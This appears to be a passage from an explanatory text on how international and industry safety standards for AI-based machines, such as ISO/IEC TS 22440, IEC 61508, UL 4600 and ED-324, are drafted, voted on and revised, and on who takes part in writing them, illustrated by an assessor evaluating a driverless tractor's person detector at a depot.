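The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. On each committee, a country can be an observer or a participating member, which commits to working on drafts and voting on them.

Suppose BSI wants an international standard for testing person detectors on driverless trucks. It sends the relevant committee a proposal that justifies the standard, names a project leader and includes at least an outline of the text. The participating members then vote, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting have to agree, and at least five of the countries in favour (four if the committee has 16 or fewer participating members) have to name experts who will do the work. The requirement for experts stops proposals that many countries like but few would help to write.

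The experts join a working group and write a working draft. Once they agree on it, the committee circulates it to its members as a committee draft and collects comments for 8 to 16 weeks. This is the main stage for settling technical disagreements between countries. The committee must respond to every comment and may go through several drafts.

The chair decides when the members have reached consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity. If truck makers kept objecting to a test with a dummy lying on the floor, the chair would have to try in good faith to resolve the objection. If that failed, the chair could go ahead, and the truck makers' side could appeal.

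Under the new rules, the chair can also skip the committee draft without a committee vote. Skipping the draft saves at least eight weeks, but a country with no expert in the working group might not see the text until it has to vote on it.

### The enquiry vote and the final vote

The next version, the enquiry draft, goes to all the national bodies for a 12-week vote. ISO calls it a draft international standard (DIS) and IEC calls it a committee draft for vote (CDV). To pass, it needs two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

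Suppose 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote on the truck standard. The participating members vote 21 to 9 in favour, which is 70 percent, and the other countries vote 8 to 2 in favour. In total, 11 of the 40 votes are negative, or 27.5 percent, so the draft fails. But a negative vote counts only if the country gives technical reasons for it. If two of the participating members that voted against the draft gave none, only 9 of the remaining 38 votes are negative, or 23.7 percent, and the draft passes.

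If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, ISO or IEC can publish it straight away. If it passes but needs technical changes, the working group revises it, and the national bodies have six weeks to vote on a final draft, with the same thresholds. If the enquiry draft fails, the committee can revise it, turn it into a less authoritative document or cancel the project.

The committee cannot make technical changes to the final draft during this vote, and it keeps comments for the next review. If somebody notices then that the truck standard tests detectors at too short a distance, the national bodies can only accept the mistake or reject the whole text. The enquiry vote is therefore the last good opportunity to correct such a mistake.

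### Deadlines and reviews

A project must reach the final-vote stage within 36 months of entering the work programme, and the enquiry stage at least six months before that limit. ISO or IEC automatically cancels projects that miss these deadlines, although a full standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. If the truck standard entered the programme on 1 January 2027, it would have to reach the enquiry stage by July 2029 and the final-vote stage by January 2030.

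The minimum periods for comments and voting take up 20 of those weeks, with 8 for the committee draft and 12 for the enquiry draft. Committees spend most of the time writing, answering comments and rewriting. A strict deadline should prevent a stalled project from occupying a subject for years. But it may encourage committees to leave out difficult topics, since dropping a disputed requirement is quicker than agreeing on one.

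Every published standard has a "stability date", the end of the period in which users can expect the text to stay the same. For a first edition, this is at most five years after publication. Before that date, the committee has to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard, and each confirmation can add up to 12 years. From May 2027, this system replaces ISO's systematic reviews. A committee can start a revision sooner, and for machine learning it would probably need to, because a standard confirmed in 2027 could otherwise remain unchanged until 2039.

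Between revisions, a certification body can ask for clarification of an unclear clause. Once the responsible group accepts the request, it has four weeks to answer. The answer can explain a requirement but cannot change it.

### Reports, specifications and full standards

A committee does not have to aim for a full standard. ISO and IEC also publish three kinds of document that need less agreement:

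| Document | Can it contain requirements? | Votes needed to publish | Length of vote | Maximum life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report (TR) | No | More than half of participating members voting | 8 weeks | None |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | Yes | More than half of participating members voting | 8 weeks | 6 years |
| Technical specification (TS) | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members voting | 8 weeks | None |
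| International standard | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | 12 weeks, then usually 6 | None |

A technical report can describe methods and explain problems, but it cannot set requirements or make recommendations. An assessor can use one as a source of questions, but cannot find that a manufacturer has failed to comply with it.

A publicly available specification is for urgent needs. It can skip the proposal vote and the committee draft, and it can begin as another organisation's document, but it is valid only for a limited time. ISO published the road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024, so if the limit is six years, ISO would have to convert it into another type of document or withdraw it by about the end of 2030.

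Committees publish a technical specification when a subject is still developing, or when they cannot agree on a full standard in time. Two specifications can offer competing solutions to the same problem, as long as neither conflicts with an international standard. A manufacturer that follows a specification has used a method that many experts accept, but others may prefer a different method.

Replacing the two votes on a full standard with a single eight-week vote saves only ten weeks of voting. It probably saves more time in negotiation, because the drafters have to satisfy fewer countries. A full standard carries more weight partly because it has to satisfy more countries, and also because World Trade Organization rules give international standards a special status.

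### Other routes to a standard

At UL, a standing technical panel maintains each standard or group of standards. Its members are people with an interest in the subject, rather than national delegations. The panel for UL 4600, for example, includes Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University. A panel can begin the next edition as soon as it finishes the last, without waiting for dozens of countries to form a position.

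For joint aviation standards, SAE International's committee votes on the draft and EUROCAE holds an open consultation on the same text. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* lists its steps as approving the project, drafting, consulting, resolving comments, approving the document and publishing it. EUROCAE's elected Council decides whether to publish. Non-members can register and comment directly on a EUROCAE draft, whereas comments on an ISO or IEC draft normally go through a national body. EUROCAE held 22 open consultations in 2025.

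In Europe, the process for a harmonised standard starts when the European Commission asks a body such as CENELEC, which handles electrical standards, for a standard that supports a particular law. CENELEC can draft a new text or adopt an international one, and its national members vote on it. The Commission then checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the Official Journal. Following the standard gives a manufacturer a presumption of conformity only after that publication.

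CENELEC often votes on an IEC draft at the same time as IEC to avoid duplicating work. CENELEC's *prEN IEC 61508-3:2025* (2025) opened for voting on 21 February 2025, the day IEC circulated the same text. A parallel vote can produce identical European and international standards, but the Commission does not have to list them.

### ED-324/ARP6983: seven years and still a draft

Aviation's joint committee began work in 2019. SAE International's statement of concerns listed the problems with existing standards and outlined what a new one would need. The committee first aimed to publish the new standard in 2022. In February 2024, SAE Update (2024) reported that the committee was still fine-tuning the text for its ballot and comparing its objectives with those of the European regulator, EASA.

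The first SAE ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was still working through them when EUROCAE opened its 45-day consultation on 1 August. At that point, SAE International and EUROCAE planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. The committee would have had to answer more than 160 comments a month to finish the 1,800 before the second ballot, plus any from the consultation.

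The target date has since moved to 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and gives the next meeting date as 7 December. That leaves just over three weeks for any remaining approvals, so a further delay would not be surprising. Under the new ISO and IEC deadline, a project that entered the work programme in 2019 would have been removed by 2023, even with an extension.

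The committee kept the first issue narrow, excluding information security and human factors as well as systems that learn in service and the two most demanding assurance levels. Separate reports on information security and human factors are also due by the end of 2026. A second issue will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The committee presents the narrow scope as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. The narrow scope probably also made agreement easier, but it means the standard does not yet cover the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

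The committee's report on use cases, which illustrates how to apply the standard, has been delayed more than the standard itself. It was due in the second quarter of 2026 and is now targeted for June 2027. If both dates hold, engineers will have the standard's objectives for about six months before they get the report's examples.

### From TR 5469 to TS 22440

ISO/IEC TS 22440 can set requirements for manufacturers, which its predecessor, ISO/IEC TR 5469, could not do because it was a technical report. The new specification has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

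BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* invited public comments on the plan for the guidance part. This part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around an AI system, and the use of AI to design or check safety functions. The tractors involve the first two. Experts from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508 are writing the series in a joint working group. This should make it harder to publish a document that AI specialists accept but safety engineers cannot use, though two communities with different habits have to agree on every clause.

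The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC catalogue. After that stage, a specification still needs an eight-week vote, and another if the committee then makes technical changes.

The committees chose a specification over a full standard, which fits a subject whose methods are still changing. Under a recent change to the voting rules, participating members of every committee involved in a joint working group's project count equally in the enquiry and final votes, according to an ISO notice reproduced by JSA, the Japanese standards association. If the committees later turn the specification into a full standard, countries that joined only the functional safety committee would have as much say in those votes as countries that joined only the AI committee.

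### IEC 61508: a third edition after 16 years

The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the enquiry draft of Part 1, was open for voting from 14 February to 9 May 2025. IEC registered the final draft of Part 2 on 29 May 2026 and expected to send it out for voting on 21 August. Genorma lists 13 November as the closing date for voting on Parts 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7.

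About 18 months passed between the close of the enquiry vote on Part 1 and the close of its final vote. The current rules allow 34 weeks for the same steps: 16 to prepare the final text, 12 to distribute it and 6 to vote. If the members approved the drafts, the new rules would put publication before the end of December, but the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

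Much of the revision updates the standard to match newer engineering practice. For example, it incorporates a 2016 technical specification on reusing existing software and extends that specification to more demanding applications. IEC (2026) also lists new requirements on software development tools and on regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. Part 2 gains requirements on common cause failures (IEC, 2026), in which one cause defeats several safeguards, as with the tractors' overloaded carts.

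The new edition contains much less about AI. In the enquiry draft, Part 1 applies directly to the simplest of TR 5469's three classes of AI technology. It applies to the middle class, which probably includes the tractors' detector, only together with the requirements of TS 22440. The new edition could therefore refer the tractors' manufacturer to a specification that has not been published yet. The final draft still refers readers to outside guidance on AI.

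IEC also deleted much of the supplementary information in the earlier committee draft of Part 3 or moved it to Part 7, where it is only guidance. The committee restored the 2010 status of semi-formal methods, which describe software in structured notations such as state diagrams, and left further detail on object-oriented programming to a separate technical report. IEC does not give the reasons for each change, but the enquiry draft incorporates many comments from earlier stages, so members probably found parts of the committee draft too long or too demanding.

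Leaving the detail on AI to another document seems reasonable, because a requirement on neural networks that became outdated in two years could stay in IEC 61508 for much longer. The 2025 drafts proposed a stability date of 2028, so the committee may return to the subject fairly soon.

### UL 4600: three editions in three years

UL published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020, the second on 15 March 2022 and the third on 17 March 2023. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* (2022), the panel wanted the second edition to be clearer and more consistent and to reflect new research. It revised the requirements on safety cases, sensors and object tracking, and the distinctions between external and independent assessment and between self-audit and self-assessment. Anyone reading an old assessment report therefore needs to know which edition the assessor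 used.

The growth of autonomous trucking prompted the third edition. UL had set up another panel to write a separate trucking standard, UL 4600-2, but its members decided that trucks and cars did not differ enough to justify one. UL merged the two panels and left the truck requirements for a later edition, which allowed the second edition to go ahead. UL (2023) reports that the third edition added the truck requirements, a more precise definition of one kind of safety performance indicator, and requirements on how a vehicle behaves after an incident.

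UL 4600 is easier to revise than IEC 61508 partly because it prescribes so little. The developer has to argue that its sensors detect what they need to and that its mixture of analysis, simulation and road tests is sufficient, but the standard does not require a particular sensor or a fixed number of test miles. Panel members could agree that developers must justify their own number of miles, even though they could never have agreed on one themselves. A new kind of sensor also does not make the standard obsolete. However, the assessor still has to deal with the disagreement about how much testing is enough in every project.

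### Assessing a system before the standard is ready

The depot's assessor cannot wait for all of these documents, so the first precaution is to name exact editions in the remit. If the contract requires compliance with "the latest edition of IEC 61508", the requirements could change halfway through the assessment. It is better to name the 2010 edition and agree that, when the third edition appears, the assessor will check whether any differences matter for the tractors. The scanner's existing certificate will still be evidence of what the certifier checked, but the assessor may want to ask more about common-cause failures.

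Drafts are fairly easy to get. DIN's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the German version of the enquiry draft of Part 1, was on sale from about €74. DIN accepted public comments on it until 28 January 2026, more than eight months after the international vote on the same text closed. IEC also sells some final drafts during the six-week vote. It offered one on machinery safety from 5 December 2025 to 16 January 2026 (IEC, 2025).

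IEC warns on its enquiry drafts that they "should not be used for reference purposes". The changes to Part 3 show why. An assessor could have failed a manufacturer for ignoring something in the committee draft that IEC then deleted before the next vote. Drafts are still a good source of questions. For example, the aviation draft treats the code that prepares images as part of the learned component, which could prompt the assessor to ask who tested that code on the tractors. If nobody did, the finding should describe the missing evidence and the danger. If it instead said "The detector does not comply with the August 2025 draft of ED-324", the manufacturer could reply that nobody has to comply with a draft.

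In aviation, EASA agrees on temporary criteria with each applicant, much as the FAA does through its issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how EASA uses "special conditions" and "certification review items" based on its guidance papers. EASA has applied them to the first AI applications from several manufacturers, and expected to give its first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

The depot has no regulator to negotiate with in this way, so the assessor should write the criteria into the assessment plan and have the depot and the manufacturer agree to them before any results arrive. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 can cover the braking code. For the detector, the criteria might be the failure budget, the AMLAS stages and a list of conditions to test. Without this agreement, a manufacturer with a poor result could search the draft standards for one that its detector meets. The final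 report should also state that no published standard fully covers the detector, so that the operations director does not mistake the assessor's criteria for an international consensus.

When TS 22440 is published, the assessor should compare it with the evidence already in the safety case. If a document is missing, the manufacturer may only need to write it. If the specification requires a test that nobody has run, such as one with people partly hidden behind carts, the manufacturer should run it, and the tractors may have to slow down until the results are available. The comparison can also show that the depot has found a danger the specification does not mention. The assessor can report that danger to BSI, preferably before the committee drafts the next edition.

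## What working groups contribute to standards, and who takes part

Members of working groups inside ISO or IEC write the text that countries later vote on. If the depot's assessor tells BSI that a draft overlooks people lying on the floor, a working group decides whether to write a clause about them.

Other working groups, which engineers set up outside the standards bodies, have no such power. They write guidance, review drafts and put forward experts. Some people belong to both kinds of group. For example, the 61508 Association nominates experts to GEL/65/1, the BSI committee that prepares Britain's position on IEC 61508, so an engineer whose employer belongs to the association has a way to influence the official text.

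### The ISA Working Group

The ISA Working Group, whose code of practice binds the depot's assessor, is a joint body of four British professional institutions. *Independent Safety Assurance Working Group*, from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE), lists them as IMechE, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), BCS and the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS).

In its terms of reference, the ISA Working Group (2013) invites assessors, their customers, academics, standards bodies and government to join. The chair and a majority of members must approve each newcomer. The group meets four times a year, and members or their employers pay for the time. Its publications express the group's own views, not necessarily those of the institutions.

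Because no national bodies have to vote, the group can publish quickly. It put a draft of its code out for public consultation in April 2008 and issued the first version that December. After the Nimrod inquiry, the group checked the code against Haddon-Cave's report and the Engineering Council's principles on risk. It circulated a revised draft in December 2011 and issued it in March 2012, but by then more than two years had passed since Haddon-Cave's report. The code's change history does not list which requirements were revised, so it is hard to tell how much the inquiry changed the code.

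The group also examines standards written by other organisations. SaRS's *Independent Safety Assurance Working Group (ISA WG) Report* (2023) describes a review of ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for dangers that arise without a fault. Members also considered new defence standards, a standard on conflicts of interest and an ISO/IEC document on AI. They planned guidance on how assessors should review the assumptions in a safety case. Such guidance would have been relevant at the depot, where nobody had checked the weight of the carts.

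According to the IET's *Independent safety assurance (ISA) and the independent safety assurance (ISA) working group*, the group holds a seminar roughly every two years. It has also run webinars, including *Assurance in a Connected World* (2020), which covered systems whose effects on the environment could harm people and recommended coordinating the safety and environmental work on them.

### The Safety-Critical Systems Club's group

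The SCSC's group on autonomous systems is easier to join. According to *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group* (Alexander, 2018), anyone can become a member by joining a mailing list and accepting the copyright policy. The group planned to write guidance for all industries, look for standards it could influence, and continue until it was no longer needed, most likely because formal standards had caught up. It has since added AI to its name.

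The group has issued four versions of its assurance objectives. The first version of *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues, 2019) covered only the computation level. The second (Alexander, Asgari and colleagues, 2020) added the architecture and platform levels. The community is small, with 21 named contributors to the first version, 18 to the second, and 12 who worked on both.

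The third version, from SCSC (2022), drew on experience from several projects that had used the second. The group found that wording one objective more clearly, on defining acceptably safe behaviour, made another unnecessary. It also reworded an objective about unfamiliar inputs, because the old text mentioned training, test and verification data, which did not fit reinforcement learning. A formal committee would have needed at least one ballot to make the same corrections.

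The group looked for gaps by comparing its objectives with other guidance, including AMLAS, UL 4600 and the OECD's principles on AI. Members tried to match each item in that guidance to an objective and explained any item that had no match. They also compared their top-level headings with those of six other frameworks, including Waymo's and Uber's. None of the six had a separate heading for other things that interact with the vehicle. At the depot, that heading might cover an automatic door that closes on a cart.

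Comparisons like these can show that a document leaves out a topic that others include, but not that every document overlooks the same danger. The documents were also not entirely independent, since AMLAS came from the University of York, where Alexander also worked. In 2022 the group still considered its objectives better justified in theory than in practice, and not yet "proven through use".

The fourth version is SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024). The group now had confidence in the objectives, so it moved the comparisons into a separate document, SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), and does not plan to update them. The comparisons justify some confidence that the objectives cover the right topics. To show that the objectives prevent accidents, somebody would have to follow up the systems whose developers used them.

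### From research to a published standard

The development of UL 4600 shows how one idea entered a standard. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) brought in Philip Koopman, a researcher with more than 20 years' experience of autonomous vehicle safety, to drive the work. Koopman proposed requiring a safety case, and the standard's panel accepted this approach. Other industries had used safety cases for decades, but building a standard around one for vehicles with no human driver was new.

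Four years later, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) described safety cases as best practice for autonomous vehicles. Wagner and Carlan are not neutral, because they work at Edge Case Research, the company Koopman represented when UL 4600 came out. More independent evidence comes from the UN group on AI in vehicles. Its experts' reading list included UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but this shows only that the experts thought these documents worth consulting. The UN regulation on automated driving now requires a safety case, but its drafters could have taken the idea from railways or nuclear power.

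The SCSC objectives are harder to trace. Published clauses do not identify who suggested them, and the code of conduct at CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

### How to comment on a draft

Participants have the most influence on a standard if they join a national committee, or a panel such as UL's, before the text is well developed. A working group often starts with no text and asks for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft. By the time the public sees the text, its structure is difficult to change.

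Commenting on a draft takes much less time. In Britain, anyone can register with BSI for free to comment. New parts of ISO 26262 opened for comment on 14 October 2026, according to BSI's committee page. SCSC forwards such invitations to its members, including one for a specification on automated vehicle trials that was open for about four weeks. In any country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC, anyone with a stake in the subject can comment during the public enquiry without joining a national standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Anyone can propose a change to UL 4600 online at any time.

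A useful comment identifies the clause, states the problem, gives a reason and supplies replacement text. Suppose a draft standard for driverless trucks contains this invented clause: "8.3 Test data shall be sufficiently representative of the operating domain." Two people object to it:

| Part of the form | Poor comment | Good comment |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | Section 8 | 8.3 |
| Problem | The data requirements are too weak. | "Sufficiently representative" has no test, so two assessors could disagree about the same data. |
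| Reason | People could die. | A detector that misses 1 person in 19,000 by day and 2 in 1,000 at night has a combined miss rate of 1.5 in 10,000. A manufacturer could report only the combined rate and hide the danger at night. |
| Replacement text | Please strengthen. | "The manufacturer shall list the operating conditions that could affect detection. For each condition, the manufacturer shall report the number of independent encounters in the test data and the number of people missed. The manufacturer shall justify any condition that has no encounters or remove it from the operating domain." |

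Both commenters are worried about the same thing, and the first is right that people could die. But the working group would have to guess what change "please strengthen" calls for, while it could paste the second comment straight into the draft. The second commenter also sensibly did not propose the depot's own limit of 2 misses in 10,000, which would be wrong for a truck with different safeguards.

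The working group may accept only part of a comment. Suppose it adopts the new text but deletes "independent" because the draft does not define the word. Without that word, a manufacturer could count 12 images of one approach as 12 encounters. The commenter should therefore answer the objection, perhaps by proposing a definition such as "All images of one vehicle approaching one person count as one encounter." Repeating the original comment would probably get the same reply. The commenter should also respond quickly, because some committees, such as the European committee on AI, have set strict time limits on resolving comments.

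### Who holds the seats

The best-documented dispute about participation concerns that committee, JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC created to write the standards for the EU's AI Act. They do not publish a list of its members. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a campaign group searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part:

| Whom they represent | People | Share |
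|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55 percent. But ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts more than 300 experts on the committee, so the search found fewer than half of them. Those it found may also be unrepresentative, because consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work online.

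The European Commission, by contrast, told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in February 2026 that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It relied on a March 2025 questionnaire, whose results are on a platform the public cannot access. The Commission has no official figures, and "independents" might include some people the campaigners counted as consultants. Only two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority. Neither count settles the matter, but CEN and CENELEC could do so by publishing a breakdown.

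A headcount would still miss some of a large company's influence. A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then discovering that "they all have the same line manager". What looks like international agreement may therefore be one company's policy. The IEEE (2026), an engineers' association, has a working group on automated driving whose members are organisations instead of individuals. Each organisation normally has one vote in such a group, however many engineers it sends, so a large company gains no extra votes, though it still benefits from having staff to write the drafts.

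### Unpaid time and missing users

Experts usually need an employer to pay for their time, and employers are more likely to do so if the standard affects their business. The people the tractors could hit have no such sponsor. UL 4600's panel included insurers, regulators and universities, but Underwriters Laboratories mentions only one consumer group among its members.

The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise be missing from standards work. On average, the Commission gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental body ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union body ETUC, while Small Business Standards (SBS) received €1.65 million. This money has to cover every subject from toys to cybersecurity. It has given them some influence on AI standards, as SBS leads the working group responsible for risk management and conformity assessment,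 and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. ECOS seems only to monitor the work. The Commission's evaluation found that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

How much this matters depends on the subject. Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* think the European process works well for making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety. They object to using it unchanged for laws on digital services, where they want the Commission to preside over the drafting. This objection is weaker for a standard on the tractors' detector, which is mostly about health and safety, but it still applies because somebody has to decide whether a visitor in a dark coat may face a higher risk than a worker in a vest. Engineers can calculate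 the difference in risk, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable.

Industry defends its role by arguing that the work needs people who know how the products behave. The Commission makes the same argument and adds that companies are the main users of the standards. The need for such knowledge is a good reason to include many engineers, but a trade unionist who has watched the night shift park carts in the aisles also has practical knowledge, and few committees include anyone like that.

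### Assessors who write the rules

Assessors have their own commercial interest, since a clause that requires more assessment brings them more work. Corporate Europe Observatory found two representatives of DEKRA, a testing and certification company, on JTC 21, and several from the consultancies Deloitte and Ernst & Young. Consultants do not have to disclose publicly who is paying them.

Groups outside the standards bodies have similar interests. One of the ISA Working Group's stated purposes is to promote the assessor's role in standards. The 61508 Association nominates experts to revise IEC 61508 and also works closely with a scheme for assessing conformity to it.

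It would be better for assessors to disclose their interests than to be excluded from working groups. Assessors who have tried to apply "sufficiently representative" to a real folder of images know why the clause fails, and without them, manufacturers, who benefit from less assessment, would do more of the drafting.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would shut out companies that supply AI and deprive the committees of expertise. That is a fair objection to banning experts with conflicts of interest, but the campaigners had also made a milder request, that the public be told the experts' employers and the consultants' clients. The Commission's only response on publishing members' identities was that somebody would have to assess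 the effect on the standards bodies' business model. A list of employers seems unlikely to reduce sales of standards. A more serious worry is that it might make some experts less frank. The SCSC group already lists contributors with their employers unless they object.

An assessor can also disclose an interest without waiting for new rules. If the depot's assessor helped write clause 8.3, the assessment plan should record this, because drafters may read a clause as they meant it rather than as the committee published it.

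The Commission also checks the committees' work. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. They separately rejected the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the AI Act's quality management rules, because its approach to risk differs from the Act's. But the Commission does not rewrite technical content, and if a committee chose a lenient test that still satisfied the law, officials would have little ground to object.

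In a decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

### Paying to read the rules

A worker who wants to know which tests the tractors passed may have to buy the standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that ISO and IEC get funding from selling their standards, most of which are behind a paywall. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the sales pay for useful work, such as organising the committees and checking the quality of the text. If the texts became free, somebody else would have to pay, and money from large companies could make the imbalance worse. Still,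 anyone who registers can read UL 4600 online for free, and the licence for the SCSC objectives allows free copying.

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as applying only once the Official Journal has published a standard's reference, and so not to drafts. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, notes that the court took no position on minutes or lists of participants.

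The Commission proposed a new law on standardisation in October 2026. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) includes access to harmonised standards among the problems behind the proposal. The Commission wants to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four and to widen participation for smaller firms, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). These aims may conflict, because a firm with one safety engineer may have to skip a comment round if the deadline is shorter, whereas a multinational can assign more engineers. In the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (SBS, 2026), published on 3 December, three small-business organisations welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation. The European Parliament and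 the member states have yet to agree on the final text.
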